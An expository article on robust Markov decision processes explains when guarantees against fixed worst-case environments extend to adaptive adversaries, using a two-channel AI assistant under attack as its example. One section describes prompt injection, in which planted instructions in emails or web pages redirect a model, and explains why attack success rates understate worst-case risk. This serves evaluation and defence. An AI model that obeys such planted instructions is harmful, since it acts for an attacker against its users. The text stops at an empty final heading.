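# When robustness to fixed worst-case environments implies robustness to adaptive adversaries

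## What is being certified, and against which adversary?

A Markov decision process is a mathematical model of a sequence of decisions. At each step the decision-maker is in some situation, chooses an action, collects a reward and moves to a new situation, with probabilities that depend on the current situation and the action. The model is used in operations research and in reinforcement learning, where a program improves its behaviour from rewards. In a *robust* Markov decision process, the decision-maker knows only a set that contains the true probabilities, and judges each way of acting by how it performs under the worst probabilities in that set.

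A decision-maker's worst-case performance depends on how the probabilities in its environment are chosen. They may be unfavourable but fixed, or an adversary may change them during the run in response to what the decision-maker has done so far. Evaluators who test a system in several bad fixed environments gather evidence about fixed environments, but often want to draw conclusions about adaptive adversaries. That inference is provably valid under some conditions, which require precise terms to state.

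### An assistant with two channels

Suppose an AI assistant handles a series of office tasks. The information for each task arrives through two channels, email and chat. The assistant opens one of them and acts on the message there. An attacker can doctor one channel at a time, for instance by replacing a supplier's bank details with their own. The task succeeds if the assistant opens the clean channel and fails if it opens the doctored one, and the next task arrives in either case.

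A *state* is everything in the current situation that affects what can happen next. The assistant can be in three states: a task is waiting, it has just acted on a genuine message, or it has just acted on a doctored one. An *action* is what it can do in a state, and its only choice is which channel to open when a task is waiting. An *episode* is one run, from the first task until the work stops. A *policy* is the rule that gives the probability of each action. It is *stationary* if those probabilities depend only on the current state, and *history-dependent* if they may also depend on anything the assistant has seen since the episode began.

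An *environment* specifies the probability of each next state for every state and action. The example has two environments, one where the attacker controls the email channel and one where the attacker controls chat. The *uncertainty set* contains all the environments the adversary may choose from, so here it has two members. In practice it is often infinite. For example, an analyst might allow every transition probability to lie anywhere within five percentage points of an estimate.

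To compare policies one needs a single number for each pair of policy and environment. Grand-Clément (2026), in *Robust Markov Decision Processes*, a set of lecture notes on the subject, uses the discounted return:

R(π, P) = E[ r₀ + γr₁ + γ²r₂ + γ³r₃ + … ]

Here π is the policy, P is the environment, rₜ is the reward at step t, and E is the average over the random choices of both the policy and the environment. The discount factor γ, between 0 and 1, makes later rewards count for less. One can also read 1 − γ as the chance that the episode ends at any given step.

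Suppose γ is 0.9 and a successful task earns a reward of 1. Each task takes two steps, one to open a channel and one to finish, and the reward comes on the second step. An assistant that never fails earns 0.9 + 0.9³ + 0.9⁵ + …, or about 4.74. An assistant that succeeds half the time earns half of that, 2.37.

A *certificate* is a proof that the policy's return is at least c against every adversary in a stated class. Testing, by contrast, gives upper bounds on the worst-case return. If a tester finds an attack that holds the assistant to a return of 3, no certificate with c above 3 can be correct for any class that includes that attack. If the attack fails, the tester still knows nothing certain about the rest of the class. A certificate also depends on the uncertainty set containing the true environment. If the set is built from data so that it does so with probability 95 per cent, the worst-case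 return over the set is a valid lower bound with probability at least 95 per cent, as one of Grand-Clément's exercises asks the student to show.

### Four adversaries, from weakest to strongest

The weakest adversary can choose only from a *tested list*, the environments that an evaluator has actually run. Its best choice is the one in which the policy got its lowest return. *Robust Markov Decision Processes*, a survey by Suilen, Badings and colleagues (2024), describes a theoretical version of such lists called "multi-environment" processes, which are finite collections of environments with the same states, actions and rewards. Roboticists use them to model the different environments a robot might face.

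A *fixed adversary* may pick any environment in the uncertainty set, but must pick before the episode and keep to it. It chooses after seeing the policy the decision-maker has committed to, so the definition already grants the attacker full knowledge of the defence. Finding the worst environment can be very hard even though the environment stays fixed during the episode. Grand-Clément proves that, for uncertainty sets in general, deciding whether a policy's worst-case return is as low as a given threshold is NP-hard. This means that nobody knows a method that is fast in every case, and most computer scientists doubt that one exists. The proof, which he adapts from Joel Goh and coauthors, builds a set whose worst environment would trace a closed route through a network, visiting every point once, and finding such a route is a classic hard problem.

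A *scheduled adversary* can choose a different environment from the uncertainty set at each step, but must fix the whole sequence in advance. An *adaptive adversary* chooses each move based on what has happened so far in the episode.

Each of these classes contains the one before. The tested list is part of the uncertainty set. A fixed adversary is a scheduled one whose plan happens never to change, and a scheduled adversary is an adaptive one that ignores what it sees. The lowest value over a larger collection can never be higher than the lowest over a smaller one, and so for any policy at all:

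worst on the tested list ≥ worst fixed environment ≥ worst schedule ≥ worst adaptive adversary

The guaranteed return can therefore only stay the same or fall along the line. Four policies for the two-channel assistant show that it can fall at any step. The evaluator in this table has tested only the environment in which the attacker holds email. The adaptive attacker sees the outcome of every finished task but has to plant the next message before the assistant opens a channel.

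| Policy | Tested list (email only) | Worst fixed environment | Worst schedule | Worst adaptive adversary |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Always opens chat | 4.74 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Learns from the first task | 4.29 | 4.29 | 0.45 | 0.45 |
| Flips one coin, then keeps to that channel | 2.37 | 2.37 | 2.37 | 0.45 |
| Flips a new coin for every task | 2.37 | 2.37 | 2.37 | 2.37 |

The assistant that always opens chat looks perfect because the evaluator never tried the other environment. This is a failure of the evaluator's search, since an attacker who just stays in the chat channel defeats the assistant completely.

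Under the learning policy, the assistant opens a channel at random for the first task, infers from the result which channel the attacker holds, and uses the other one for all later tasks. Against any fixed attacker, only the first task is at risk, so the policy's expected value is half of 0.9 plus the full value of all later tasks, or 4.29. An attacker can defeat this policy with a schedule, doctoring email for the first task and chat from then on. The assistant correctly infers that chat was safe during the first task, then uses it for every later task, so it earns only the 0.45 from the first. The attacker doesn't need to observe the assistant, because the attacker's own first move determines which channel the assistant uses later.

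With the single coin flip, no plan made in advance can beat even odds, because the attacker does not know how the coin will fall. An attacker who is watching learns the result after one task and tampers with the channel the coin selected for the rest of the episode.

The past choices of the assistant that flips a new coin each time carry no information about its next one, so its return is the same against all four adversaries. In a fixed environment, however, this policy earns little more than half as much as the learning policy. Grand-Clément compares the same two policies in an example with this structure and concludes more generally that history-dependent policies gain by exploiting what they learn during the episode, and that this gain vanishes if an adversary can change the environment after each state the adversary observes.

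"Adaptive" also covers a range of strengths, so anyone reading a certificate needs to know which adversaries it applies to. An attacker who could see which channel the assistant was opening and tamper with it at that moment would hold every policy in the table to zero. Grand-Clément separates adversaries that move before seeing the current state, after seeing the state but before seeing the action, and after seeing both. In a small example from Suilen and colleagues, an adversary that sees the action can hold the decision-maker to an expected reward of 55, while one that must commit beforehand can get it no lower than 75.

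### The other meaning of "adaptive"

So far, "adaptive" has described what an attacker may do within one episode. Security researchers also call an attack adaptive when its author tuned it against a particular defence, typically by trying many variants over many separate trials and keeping whatever worked. Some attacks are adaptive in both senses. To distinguish the two, we use *adaptive adversary* for an attacker that reacts within the episode and *defence-aware search* for tuning an attack across trials against a known target.

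Search and reaction solve different problems for the attacker, as the table shows. Search is enough against the assistant that always opens chat. A tester who tries the second environment sees the return drop from 4.74 to zero, though that environment does not react to the assistant. Searching over fixed environments does not help against the assistant that flips a coin once to pick a channel and keeps to it. Ten thousand trials with the doctored channel chosen in advance will average 2.37, however cleverly the tester chooses. A crude script that doctors whichever channel the assistant used last lowers that figure to 0.45 on the first attempt, without tuning.

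In terms of the ordering, defence-aware search is a way to find the worst member of a class. The worst case is defined as if the attacker had already found that member, but real attackers need trials to find it. Reacting within the episode, by contrast, enlarges the class. An attacker can do both by using many trials to tune a script that reacts. The distinction also assumes that trials are separate. If the assistant carries memories from one conversation to the next, an apparent series of trials may be a single long episode.

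For assistants built on language models, the doctored message is usually a *prompt injection*. An attacker puts instructions in content the model will read, such as an email, a web page or a shared file, to redirect the model. The model receives the user's request and the planted instructions in the same stream of text and may follow the planted ones instead. Evaluators mostly report an *attack success rate*, the share of test cases in which the attacker reached their goal.

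That rate is an average over a tested list, but a certificate concerns the worst case. Suppose an evaluator runs 200 injected messages once each and 4 succeed, giving an attack success rate of 2 per cent. An attacker who can choose the message would send one of those 4 and, if it works reliably, succeed close to 100 per cent of the time. Running each message repeatedly and taking the highest success rate of any single message brings the measure closer to the worst case on the list. It still doesn't show whether the list included the worst message available, or whether an attacker who could respond to the assistant partway through the task would succeed more often than with any message written beforehand.

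### A model built for estimation errors

Robust Markov decision processes were not designed with attackers in mind. The literature on them goes back at least to a 1973 paper by Satia and Lave, who confined the unknown transition probabilities to a region bounded by linear constraints and proposed an algorithm for finding good policies. Computer scientists later worked on closely related models in which each transition probability has a lower and an upper bound. The modern theory dates from 2005, when Iyengar and, independently, Nilim and El Ghaoui published the papers on which most later work builds.

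Transition probabilities estimated from past data are slightly wrong, and the policy that is best for the estimate can do badly under the true probabilities. To guard against this statistical error, *Robust dynamic programming* (Iyengar, 2002), the technical report that preceded the journal article, uses an adversary that chooses the probabilities from an uncertainty set. It builds these sets from confidence regions, the ranges that contain the true value with a chosen probability.

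Both 2005 papers also distinguished an adversary that keeps its choice from one that may revise it. Iyengar called them static and dynamic, and Nilim and El Ghaoui called them time-stationary and time-varying. The static version describes estimation errors accurately, because measuring the true probabilities badly does not change them, and Iyengar warned that the dynamic version is inappropriate in many such applications. For an assistant under attack, the real threat is an attacker who reacts, and the fixed environment is a simplification that makes testing practical. It therefore matters that Iyengar also found a case in which the two adversaries are equally harmful. If the policy is stationary, and the adversary's choice in one place never limits its choice in another, the adversary gains nothing from being able to change the environment during the episode.

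## When is the worst fixed environment as bad as an adaptive adversary?

We can represent an environment as a table with one row of next-state probabilities for each pair of a state s and an action a. Let U be the uncertainty set, and let U(s, a) be the set of all rows that the environments in U contain at the pair (s, a). The set U is *sa-rectangular* if picking any row from each U(s, a), independently, always produces an environment in U. Equivalently, U is the Cartesian product of the sets U(s, a). This is the precise form of the condition that the adversary's choice in one place must never limit its choice in another. The name comes from the rectangle, in which every permitted horizontal position goes with every permitted vertical one, unlike a disc, where a point at the far right cannot also be near the top.

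To illustrate this with the two-channel assistant, suppose a slightly different attacker doctors each email with some probability between 0 and 0.3 and each chat message with some probability between 0 and 0.1. Attacking one channel doesn't limit the attacker on the other, so any email probability can go with any chat probability, and the uncertainty set is sa-rectangular. The earlier attacker held exactly one channel, so doctoring email meant leaving chat clean. The resulting set satisfies only a weaker condition, s-rectangularity, which allows links between the actions in one state but not between states. Sets built from data are often sa-rectangular by construction. In the typical case that Grand-Clément gives, the analyst estimates each row separately and admits every row within a chosen distance of its estimate.

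### The theorem

Let π be a stationary policy, and let U be sa-rectangular and compact. Compactness here means that U contains the limit of every convergent sequence of its members, which guarantees that a worst environment exists. Every finite set is compact. An adaptive adversary is a rule κ that takes in everything that has happened so far, including the current state s and action a, and returns a row from U(s, a). Then

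min over adaptive adversaries κ of R(π, κ) = min over environments P in U of R(π, P)

The lowest return that any adaptive adversary can force on the policy equals the policy's return in the worst fixed environment. Scheduled adversaries are between fixed environments and adaptive adversaries in strength, so the worst schedule gives the same return.

Iyengar proved this as a lemma comparing "dynamic" and "static" adversaries. His proof covers policies that always take the same action in a given state, and he remarked that the technique extends to randomised policies. Grand-Clément covers randomised policies directly, against an adversary that sees the action before moving. Under sa-rectangularity, seeing the action first gives the adversary no advantage, because an adversary that must commit earlier can choose a separate row for every state and action.

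The theorem is useful to an evaluator because it makes the search smaller. An adaptive adversary is a rule over all possible histories, whose number grows exponentially with the length of the episode, while a fixed environment is a single table. An evaluator who knows the policy's exact worst return over those tables has a guaranteed lower bound on its return against every adaptive adversary that draws its rows from U, without simulating any of them.

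### Why it holds

For any policy, the minimum return against adaptive adversaries is never higher than the minimum across fixed environments, and this half of the theorem needs no assumptions. The other half, which needs proof, is that no adaptive adversary can push the return below its value in the worst fixed environment.

When the policy π is fixed, the adversary faces an ordinary Markov decision process. Its states are the state-action pairs (s, a), and its actions at (s, a) are the rows p in U(s, a). The decision-maker's expected reward at each step depends only on s, a and p, and the adversary tries to minimize the total. After the adversary picks p, the next state is s′ with probability p(s′), and the policy then takes action a′ with probability π(a′|s′), so the next pair is (s′, a′) with probability p(s′)π(a′|s′).

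This step relies on the policy being *stationary*. If the policy's next action depended on earlier events, the current pair would not determine the probabilities of the next pair, so the pairs would not fully describe the adversary's situation.

An ordinary decision process always has a stationary best solution. To see why, let w(s, a) be the solution of

w(s, a) = min over p in U(s, a) of Σ p(s′) [ r(s, a, s′) + γ Σ π(a′|s′) w(s′, a′) ]

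where the outer sum runs over next states s′, the inner sum runs over next actions a′, and r(s, a, s′) is the reward for the transition. Exactly one solution exists. If two people start from different guesses for w and each replaces their guess with the right-hand side, the largest difference between them shrinks at least by the factor γ, so repeated replacement brings every guess to the same place.

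Now let an adaptive adversary do anything it likes. Whatever has happened before, and whichever row it picks at the current pair, the expected reward plus γ times the expected w of the next pair is at least w(s, a), because w(s, a) is the minimum over all the rows on offer. Applying this n times in succession gives

expected discounted reward over n steps + γⁿ × (expected w at that point) ≥ w at the start

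Rewards are bounded and γ is below 1, so over an unlimited horizon the term with γⁿ vanishes as n grows. The policy's return at the start is therefore at least w, even if the adversary's choices depend on history. An adversary that always uses the minimising row at each pair turns each inequality into an equality and reaches w exactly. Compactness ensures that such a row exists. History doesn't help the adversary because it faces the same future each time it returns to a pair, so a row that is best on the first visit is best on every later visit.

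The adversary's best plan is thus a list with one row for each state-action pair. *Sa-rectangularity* guarantees that this list is an environment in U. A fixed adversary could therefore pick that environment before the episode begins and do as much damage as the adaptive one. Without rectangularity, the list might combine rows from different environments, and U might contain no environment with all of those rows.

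Iyengar's own proof shows that the result does not require compactness. He picks rows within ε of the minimum, follows the same induction, and lets ε go to zero. The two worst-case values still agree, even if no single environment attains them. His argument also covers countably infinite state spaces.

### What the robust Bellman equation computes

Averaging w over the policy's actions gives v(s), the worst-case return from state s, and turns the equation above into the *robust Bellman equation* for a given policy:

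v(s) = Σ π(a|s) × min over p in U(s, a) of Σ p(s′) [ r(s, a, s′) + γ v(s′) ]

Here the outer sum runs over actions. The equation's solution gives the worst-case return from every state, and the minimising rows form a single environment that is worst for every starting state. An evaluator who has found that environment doesn't need to search again for a different starting state.

Take the assistant that flips a new coin for every task, against the attacker who can doctor up to 30 per cent of emails and 10 per cent of chat messages. When a task is waiting, the minimising rows are the ones with the highest doctoring probabilities. The assistant then meets a genuine message with probability 0.5 × 0.7 + 0.5 × 0.9 = 0.8. With γ = 0.9, and a reward of 1 on the step after a genuine message, the equations become

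v(waiting) = 0.9 × [0.8 × v(genuine) + 0.2 × v(doctored)]

v(genuine) = 1 + 0.9 × v(waiting)

v(doctored) = 0.9 × v(waiting)

and their solution is v(waiting) = 0.72/0.19, or about 3.79. By the theorem, an attacker who watches every move and varies the doctoring rates within the same limits also cannot push the return below 3.79.

An evaluator who varied one thing at a time would miss this. Raising only the email rate to its limit leaves a return of 4.03, and raising only the chat rate leaves 4.50. Under sa-rectangularity the adversary may use every allowance together, so the worst environment usually has many bad rows at once. Each row enters the equation linearly, so it is enough to test the extreme rows of each U(s, a), but the number of combinations still grows quickly, and two extreme rows at each of 20 pairs give over a million environments.

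The Bellman equation avoids that enumeration. One starts with any guess for v, substitutes it into the right-hand side, and repeats. Each sweep solves a separate small minimisation at each pair and multiplies the largest error by at most γ. Rectangularity accounts for the whole difference from general uncertainty sets, for which finding the worst environment is NP-hard. In the set used in Grand-Clément's hardness proof, the probabilities flowing into each state must add up to 1, as must those flowing out, so the rows cannot be chosen independently.

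A bound also takes much less work to check than to find. If a proposed v never exceeds the right-hand side of the equation, it never exceeds the true worst-case return. Iyengar uses this property to write policy evaluation as an optimisation problem. For the coin-flipping assistant, suppose someone proposes 3.70 for a waiting task, 4.33 after a genuine message and 3.33 after a doctored one. The right-hand sides come to 3.717, 4.33 and 3.33. No proposed value exceeds its right-hand side, so 3.70 is a valid lower bound on the worst-case return for a waiting task. Checking this doesn't require finding the worst environment or trusting whoever found it.

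### Evaluating a policy is not the same as finding the best one

The theorem concerns a policy that someone has already chosen. A neighbouring result concerns the best return that any policy can guarantee, and the literature often presents the two together. The equation for the best policy replaces the average over actions with a maximum:

v(s) = max over a of min over p in U(s, a) of Σ p(s′) [ r(s, a, s′) + γ v(s′) ]

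In the example, the assistant does best by always opening chat, the channel with the lower limit on doctoring. This guarantees 0.81/0.19, or about 4.26, compared with 3.79 for the coin flip. Solving this equation takes more computation than solving an ordinary decision problem, but not prohibitively more. On random problems with 500 states and ten actions, Iyengar's robust method and the standard method both needed about 150 sweeps, but the robust method took slightly less than twice as long. At 2,000 states, it took nearly five times as long.

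Nilim and El Ghaoui, in *Robustness in Markov Decision Problems with Uncertain Transition Matrices*, prove an equality of this second kind. In their setting, the decision-maker minimises cost and the adversary, whom they call nature, maximises it. They show that, with discounting and an unlimited horizon, the optimal cost is the same whether nature must keep its choice or may vary it over time, and whether the decision-maker must use a stationary policy or may let its actions also depend on the time. Because this result concerns the optimal cost, it does not by itself establish that a suboptimal policy does equally well against both adversaries. An evaluator usually has to test a trained policy that nobody believes to be optimal, and the relevant result for such a policy is Iyengar's lemma, which holds for every stationary policy. Iyengar presents this as an advance on earlier work by Bagnell,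 Ng and Schneider, who had compared only the optimal policies, and only for convex uncertainty sets.

Grand-Clément proves that, for compact sa-rectangular sets, no policy guarantees more than the best stationary one, whether the adversary is fixed or adaptive. His proof uses the fact that the adversary can choose the worst row for each action separately. The adversary therefore doesn't need to know which action the decision-maker favours, and loses nothing by moving first. Once the environment is known, the decision-maker faces an ordinary decision process, in which some stationary policy is optimal.

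This seems to conflict with Iyengar's remark that stationary policies are not optimal against a static adversary. If "optimal" means having the highest guaranteed return, Grand-Clément's proof contradicts the remark for these sets. The remark makes sense if it refers to performance in environments milder than the worst, where a policy that learns can earn more.

The best possible guarantee over fixed environments equals the best possible guarantee against adaptive adversaries, but a policy with memory that achieves the first may not achieve the second. Only a stationary policy is sure to have the same guarantee in both settings.

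### Episodes with a deadline

The proof assumed that the adversary faces the same future each time it returns to a pair. This assumption holds if the episode never ends. It also holds if the episode ends with the same probability 1 − γ at every step, because the time elapsed then gives no information about the time left. The assumption fails when the episode has a fixed number of steps.

Consider an episode of at most two steps, with no discounting. The decision-maker has one state, X, and one action, so its policy is stationary. The adversary has two possible rows at X. One causes a loss of 2 and ends the episode, and the other causes a loss of 1.5 and returns to X. The uncertainty set is sa-rectangular because only one state-action pair is uncertain.

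| The adversary's plan | Loss at step 1 | Loss at step 2 | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Always end the episode | 2 | – | 2 |
| Always return to X | 1.5 | 1.5 | 3 |
| Return to X, then end the episode | 1.5 | 2 | 3.5 |

The worst fixed choice gives a loss of 3, and changing the choice midway raises the loss to 3.5. The fixed adversary does no better by mixing the two rows at random. If it ends the episode with probability q at each visit, the expected loss is 3 − 0.5q − 0.5q², which is highest when q is zero.

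The policy is stationary and the set is rectangular, so both of those conditions hold, but X omits the number of steps left. The adversary's best row depends on that number. The smaller loss is worth choosing with two steps left, because it leaves room for another loss, but not with one step left. An environment defined on X alone can't make this switch. The adversary can do so without observing anything, since a schedule fixed in advance, returning first and ending second, causes the maximum loss.

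Including the time remaining in the state restores the equality. Suppose X is split into two states, "X with two steps left" and "X with one step left". An environment then has a separate row for each, so one environment in the enlarged set returns to X from the first and ends the episode from the second, at a cost of 3.5. Grand-Clément notes that his results carry over to finite horizons when each period has its own copy of the states. The policy may then also depend on the time remaining and still count as stationary, because the time is part of the state.

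This repair works by strengthening the fixed adversary. A fixed environment on the enlarged states is equivalent to a schedule on the original ones, so the adaptive worst case stays at 3.5 and the fixed worst case rises to the same value. Testers also have more environments to cover. With two possible rows and a ten-step episode, there are two environments without the clock and 1,024 with it. Whether the extra environments are realistic depends on what the uncertainty represents. Iyengar contrasts road traffic, where conditions at a junction may have changed by the time a vehicle returns, with a data network, where a packet can return to the same node before conditions change. An attacker who can count steps resembles the road traffic case because it can change conditions between visits, however fast the system runs.

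In the two-step example the difference is half a unit, but it can be much larger. Suppose the loss for ending the episode is 10 instead of 2, and the episode lasts up to six steps. Always ending gives a loss of 10, always returning gives 9, and the most harmful fixed random mixture of the two gives an expected loss of about 11.9. An adversary that inflicts 1.5 on each of the first five steps and 10 on the last inflicts 17.5 in total. A deadline favours an attacker who does modest harm for as long as possible and saves the destructive move for the end, which an environment cannot do if its behaviour doesn't depend on the time step.

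Nilim and El Ghaoui preferred the fixed model for finite horizons because it is easier to build statistically sound uncertainty sets for a process that does not change. But the resulting problem appeared hard to solve, so they solved the time-varying version instead, as a cautious bound on the cost. They prove that, with discounting, the difference between the two optimal costs shrinks to zero geometrically as the horizon grows, at a rate given by the discount factor. In the original example, with losses of 2 and 1.5 and a discount factor of 0.9, the difference over N steps is 0.5 × 0.9ᴺ⁻¹, which is 0.45 for two steps, 0.19 for ten and 0.003 for fifty.

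A short argument extends this from optimal costs to any given stationary policy. Suppose the cost of a single step is never negative and never more than C. An adaptive adversary can do no more harm in N steps than in an unlimited episode, where the theorem makes it equal to the worst fixed environment. Cutting that unlimited episode off after N steps removes at most γᴺC/(1 − γ) from the cost. The gap for an N-step episode is therefore at most

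γᴺC/(1 − γ)

For C = 2, γ = 0.9 and fifty steps, the bound is about 0.1. With γ = 0.99, it rises to about 121, which is uninformative because the discounted cost over fifty steps can't exceed about 79. Without discounting, the gap need not shrink as episodes get longer. In the original example, the adversary that changes its choice at the last step stays exactly 0.5 ahead at any episode length. For short episodes in which late losses count as much as early ones, the evaluator has to include the time step in the state.

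## What if the adversary's choices in different states are linked?

If the uncertainty set is not rectangular, an adversary may gain by changing the environment during an episode, even one without a deadline. A set can be non-rectangular when one unknown quantity affects several states. Suppose a hospital models a disease with a mild and a severe stage and does not know how aggressive the disease is. A more aggressive disease gets worse faster in both stages, so fast decline in the mild stage never occurs with slow decline in the severe stage. If we plot the two rates on a graph, the possible environments lie along a curve, whereas a rectangular set would fill the box around it.

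Fixed and adaptive adversaries remain equally harmful under this link because the most aggressive form of the disease is the worst case in both stages. An adversary who could choose separately for each stage would choose it both times. The equality can fail when the value that is worst in one state is favourable in another. Suppose the unknown quantity is how strongly patients respond to a drug that helps in the severe stage but causes complications in the mild one. The worst case is then a strong response in the mild stage and a weak response in the severe stage, so an adversary who could change the response as a patient moved between stages could do more harm than any constant response.

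### Two good test results and a return of zero

Grand-Clément gives a small example of such a conflict. A system has two states, left and right, and only one action, so its only policy is stationary. It earns a reward of 1 each time it stays in the same state. One environment always sends the system to the left state, and another always sends it to the right. The uncertainty set contains these two environments and all their mixtures. In each mixture, the next state is left with some probability λ, whatever the current state, so the hidden parameter λ governs both states.

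Suppose the system starts on the left and γ = 0.9. If the environment always sends it left, it never moves and earns 1 + 0.9 + 0.81 + …, or 10. If the environment always sends it right, it loses the first reward, then stays there and earns 9 in total. An evaluator who ran these two tests would conclude that the system does well in both.

Mixtures are worse because the system wanders. The first reward arrives with probability λ. At each later step the system stays on the left with probability λ² or on the right with probability (1 − λ)², so the return is

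λ + 9[λ² + (1 − λ)²]

This is lowest at λ = 17/36, where it is about 4.99. No fixed environment in the set does more damage.

Now suppose the adversary alternates between sending the system right and left, starting with right. The system moves at every step and its return is 0. The adversary can plan the whole sequence beforehand without observing the system, because it knows the starting state and each move determines the next state. So the certified bound of 4.99, which is correct for a fixed adversary, is false for one whose choices vary over time, even if an evaluator shows that the adversary can't observe the system.

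The loss depends on how often the adversary switches. When a plan uses only the two extreme environments, the system loses exactly one reward per switch, and a switch at step t adds 0.9ᵗ to the loss. Sending the system right forever is a single switch at step 0, so the loss is 1.

### The rectangular hull

The *rectangular hull* of an uncertainty set is the smallest rectangular set that contains it. To construct the hull, we collect the rows that the original set allows at each state and permit every combination of them. In the example, the hull contains a fixed environment that sends the system from left to right and from right to left. No single value of λ produces this environment, so it is not in the original set. Its return is 0, the same as for the alternating schedule.

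The hull gives the right answer for any adversary that sees the current state before it moves. The system is in one state at a time, so at each step this adversary needs just one environment that has the row it wants for that state. It can use a different environment at the next state, so the link between states never restricts it. Grand-Clément proves that, for a stationary policy and a compact uncertainty set, the lowest return this adversary can force equals the return in the worst fixed environment of the hull.

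There are two hulls, one for an adversary who sees only the state and one for an adversary who also sees the action. The two-channel assistant's uncertainty set is already s-rectangular, so its s-rectangular hull is the set itself, and the assistant that flips a new coin for every task keeps its guarantee of 2.37. The sa-rectangular hull adds an environment in which the attacker doctors both channels, which lowers the guarantee to 0. That guarantee is correct for an attacker who sees the assistant's choice before tampering, but needlessly low for one who has to plant the message before the assistant chooses.

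For a stationary policy and an uncertainty set U, the worst-case returns are ordered as follows:

worst fixed environment in U
≥ worst schedule
≥ worst adversary that sees the state = worst fixed environment in the s-rectangular hull
≥ worst adversary that also sees the action = worst fixed environment in the sa-rectangular hull

A bound computed over the sa-rectangular hull therefore holds against every adversary that takes its moves from U. The s-rectangular hull is enough if the adversary must move before it sees the action. Either bound may be too pessimistic, because the hull can contain environments that the real adversary cannot produce. A bound computed over only the fixed members of U may be too optimistic. The choice between them depends on what the hidden parameter represents. The aggressiveness of a disease may really be constant, in which case using the hull can lose a valid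 guarantee, as it would lose the 4.99 in the example. An attacker who controls one account that a language-model agent consults in several situations also links states, but can change what the account contains, so a bound over the fixed members may be too optimistic.

### When the adversary cannot see the current state

Some adversaries know everything up to the previous step but have to commit to an environment before they see where the system is now. Grand-Clément treats this as a problem of partial observation. The adversary holds a *belief* b, which gives the probability that the system is in each state. After the first step, the belief is simply the row that the adversary's last choice assigned to the last state and action. If w(b) is the lowest return the adversary can force from belief b, then

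w(b) = min over P in U of Σ b(s) Σ π(a|s) [ Σ P(s′|s, a) r(s, a, s′) + γ w(P(·|s, a)) ]

where the sums run over current states s, actions a and next states s′, and P(·|s, a) is the row that becomes the next belief. The adversary must now pick one environment P for all the states at once, so the link does restrict it.

In the example, w(b) is the smaller of the two probabilities in b. It is 0 if the adversary knows the starting state. If the system is equally likely to start on either side, w(b) is 0.5, because the adversary has to guess once and then knows where the system is. The worst environment in the hull still returns 0 in that case, so the hull is too pessimistic by 0.5.

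The difference grows if the adversary never learns where the system is. Suppose it has only noisy control and can set λ anywhere between 0.25 and 0.75. With the system starting on the left, the returns are:

| Adversary | Full control (λ from 0 to 1) | Noisy control (λ from 0.25 to 0.75) |
|---|---|---|
| Fixed at the highest λ | 10 | 6.38 |
| Fixed at the lowest λ | 9 | 5.88 |
| Worst fixed environment | 4.99 | 4.99 |
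| Worst schedule | 0 | 3.63 |
| Sees the current state (same as the hull) | 0 | 2.50 |

Under noisy control, relying on the worst fixed environment would overstate the guarantee against a schedule by 1.36, and relying on the hull would understate it by 1.13. Knowing the earlier states does not help the adversary, because the next state has the same distribution from either side. The adversary gains only if it sees the current state before it chooses.

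Repeated substitution solves this equation too, but the unknown is now a function on a continuous range of beliefs instead of one number per state. The best policy may also need to vary over time. In a four-state example with a discount factor of 0.5, Grand-Clément finds that the best policy against such an adversary uses different action probabilities at the first step than later and guarantees 0.3125, compared with 0.3 for the best stationary policy.

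### Finding the worst fixed environment can be harder

The left-right example has only one parameter, so an evaluator can plot the return against it. In general the search is NP-hard. Grand-Clément shows in his 2026 notes that it remains NP-hard even under the tightest possible link, where every state has the same row. He acknowledges using ChatGPT to find the proof.

The proof starts from a network of people, some of whom know each other. The system has one state for each person, plus a starting state. The adversary picks a single probability distribution p over the people, and at every step the system draws the next person from p. The policy earns 0 when two successive people know each other, and 1 when they don't or when the same person is drawn twice in a row. With γ = 0.5 and no reward on the step out of the starting state, the discount weights add up to 1, so the return is the probability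 that two independent draws from p do not give a pair of acquaintances.

The adversary can make that probability small by spreading p evenly over a group in which everyone knows everyone else. If the group has k members, the only way to earn a reward is to draw the same person twice, which has probability 1/k. A theorem of Motzkin and Straus implies that spreading p evenly over the largest such group is optimal for the adversary. Deciding whether the worst-case return is at most 1/k is therefore equivalent to deciding whether there are k people who all know each other, which is a classic hard problem.

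An adversary that can change p over time has a much easier task. It can reduce the return to 0 by alternating between any two people who know each other. The left-right system is essentially this construction with two people. Even if an evaluator put enormous effort into finding the exact worst fixed environment, a short script that alternates between two settings would do more harm.

### Linked states reward policies that learn

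When states are linked, what happens in one also gives information about the others, and a policy with memory can use this against a fixed adversary. In another example from Grand-Clément, the system again goes left or right with probabilities that don't depend on where it is, but now the decision-maker bets at each step on whether it will stay where it is or move. A correct bet on staying gives a reward of 0, a correct bet on moving gives 1, and a wrong bet of either kind gives −1.

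The best stationary policy bets on staying two-thirds of the time. Its expected payoff is −1/3 per step whether the system stays or moves, so with γ = 0.9 its return is −3.33. A learning policy plays the same way for two steps, then always bets that the system will keep going to the side it went to first. Its return in the worst fixed environment is higher, at −2.66.

As with the two-channel assistant, an adversary that follows a schedule reverses the ranking of the two policies. It sends the system to one side at the first step and to the other side from then on. The learning policy loses every bet from the third step onwards, and its return falls to −8.73. The stationary policy still gets −3.33, because no adversary that moves before seeing the bet can change its expected payoff. This stationary policy does equally well against fixed and scheduled adversaries even though the uncertainty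 set is not rectangular. Rectangularity would guarantee this equality for every stationary policy and every reward.

### Why dynamic programming needs rectangular sets

Dynamic programming means solving a Bellman equation instead of searching over whole environments. In *Dynamic Programming—Compatible Uncertainty Sets in Robust Markov Decision Processes*, Grand-Clément, Si and Wang (2024) conclude that only s-rectangular and sa-rectangular uncertainty sets permit this if the method has to work for all rewards.

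The robust Bellman equation takes a separate minimum in each state, so its solution is the worst-case return over the hull, whatever set the analyst started with. In the left-right example, the solution is 0, although the return in the worst fixed environment is 4.99, and the analyst can't detect this difference from the calculation alone. The solution is correct for the original set only if one environment in that set attains the minimum in every state at once. Grand-Clément and colleagues call this condition simultaneous solvability.

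This can fail even in a single step. If the system starts on the left or right with equal probability, every λ gives an expected first-step reward of 0.5. But the minimum reward on each side, taken separately, is 0, so the average of the minima is also 0. Whenever a set lacks a combination of rows that matters, some choice of rewards produces such a gap.

The Bellman equation can still work when the set is not rectangular. It works for Grand-Clément's example of a set containing the four corners of a square and its centre, because the centre is never the only minimiser. The exact condition is that the set becomes rectangular once we add all mixtures of its members. His notes also prove that, for convex compact sets with at least two states and two actions, a policy that is optimal from every starting distribution exists for every reward and discount factor if and only if the set is s-rectangular.

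Grand-Clément and colleagues point out that analysts can still study other sets with approximations, or with algorithms designed for a particular kind of set.

### Shared factors

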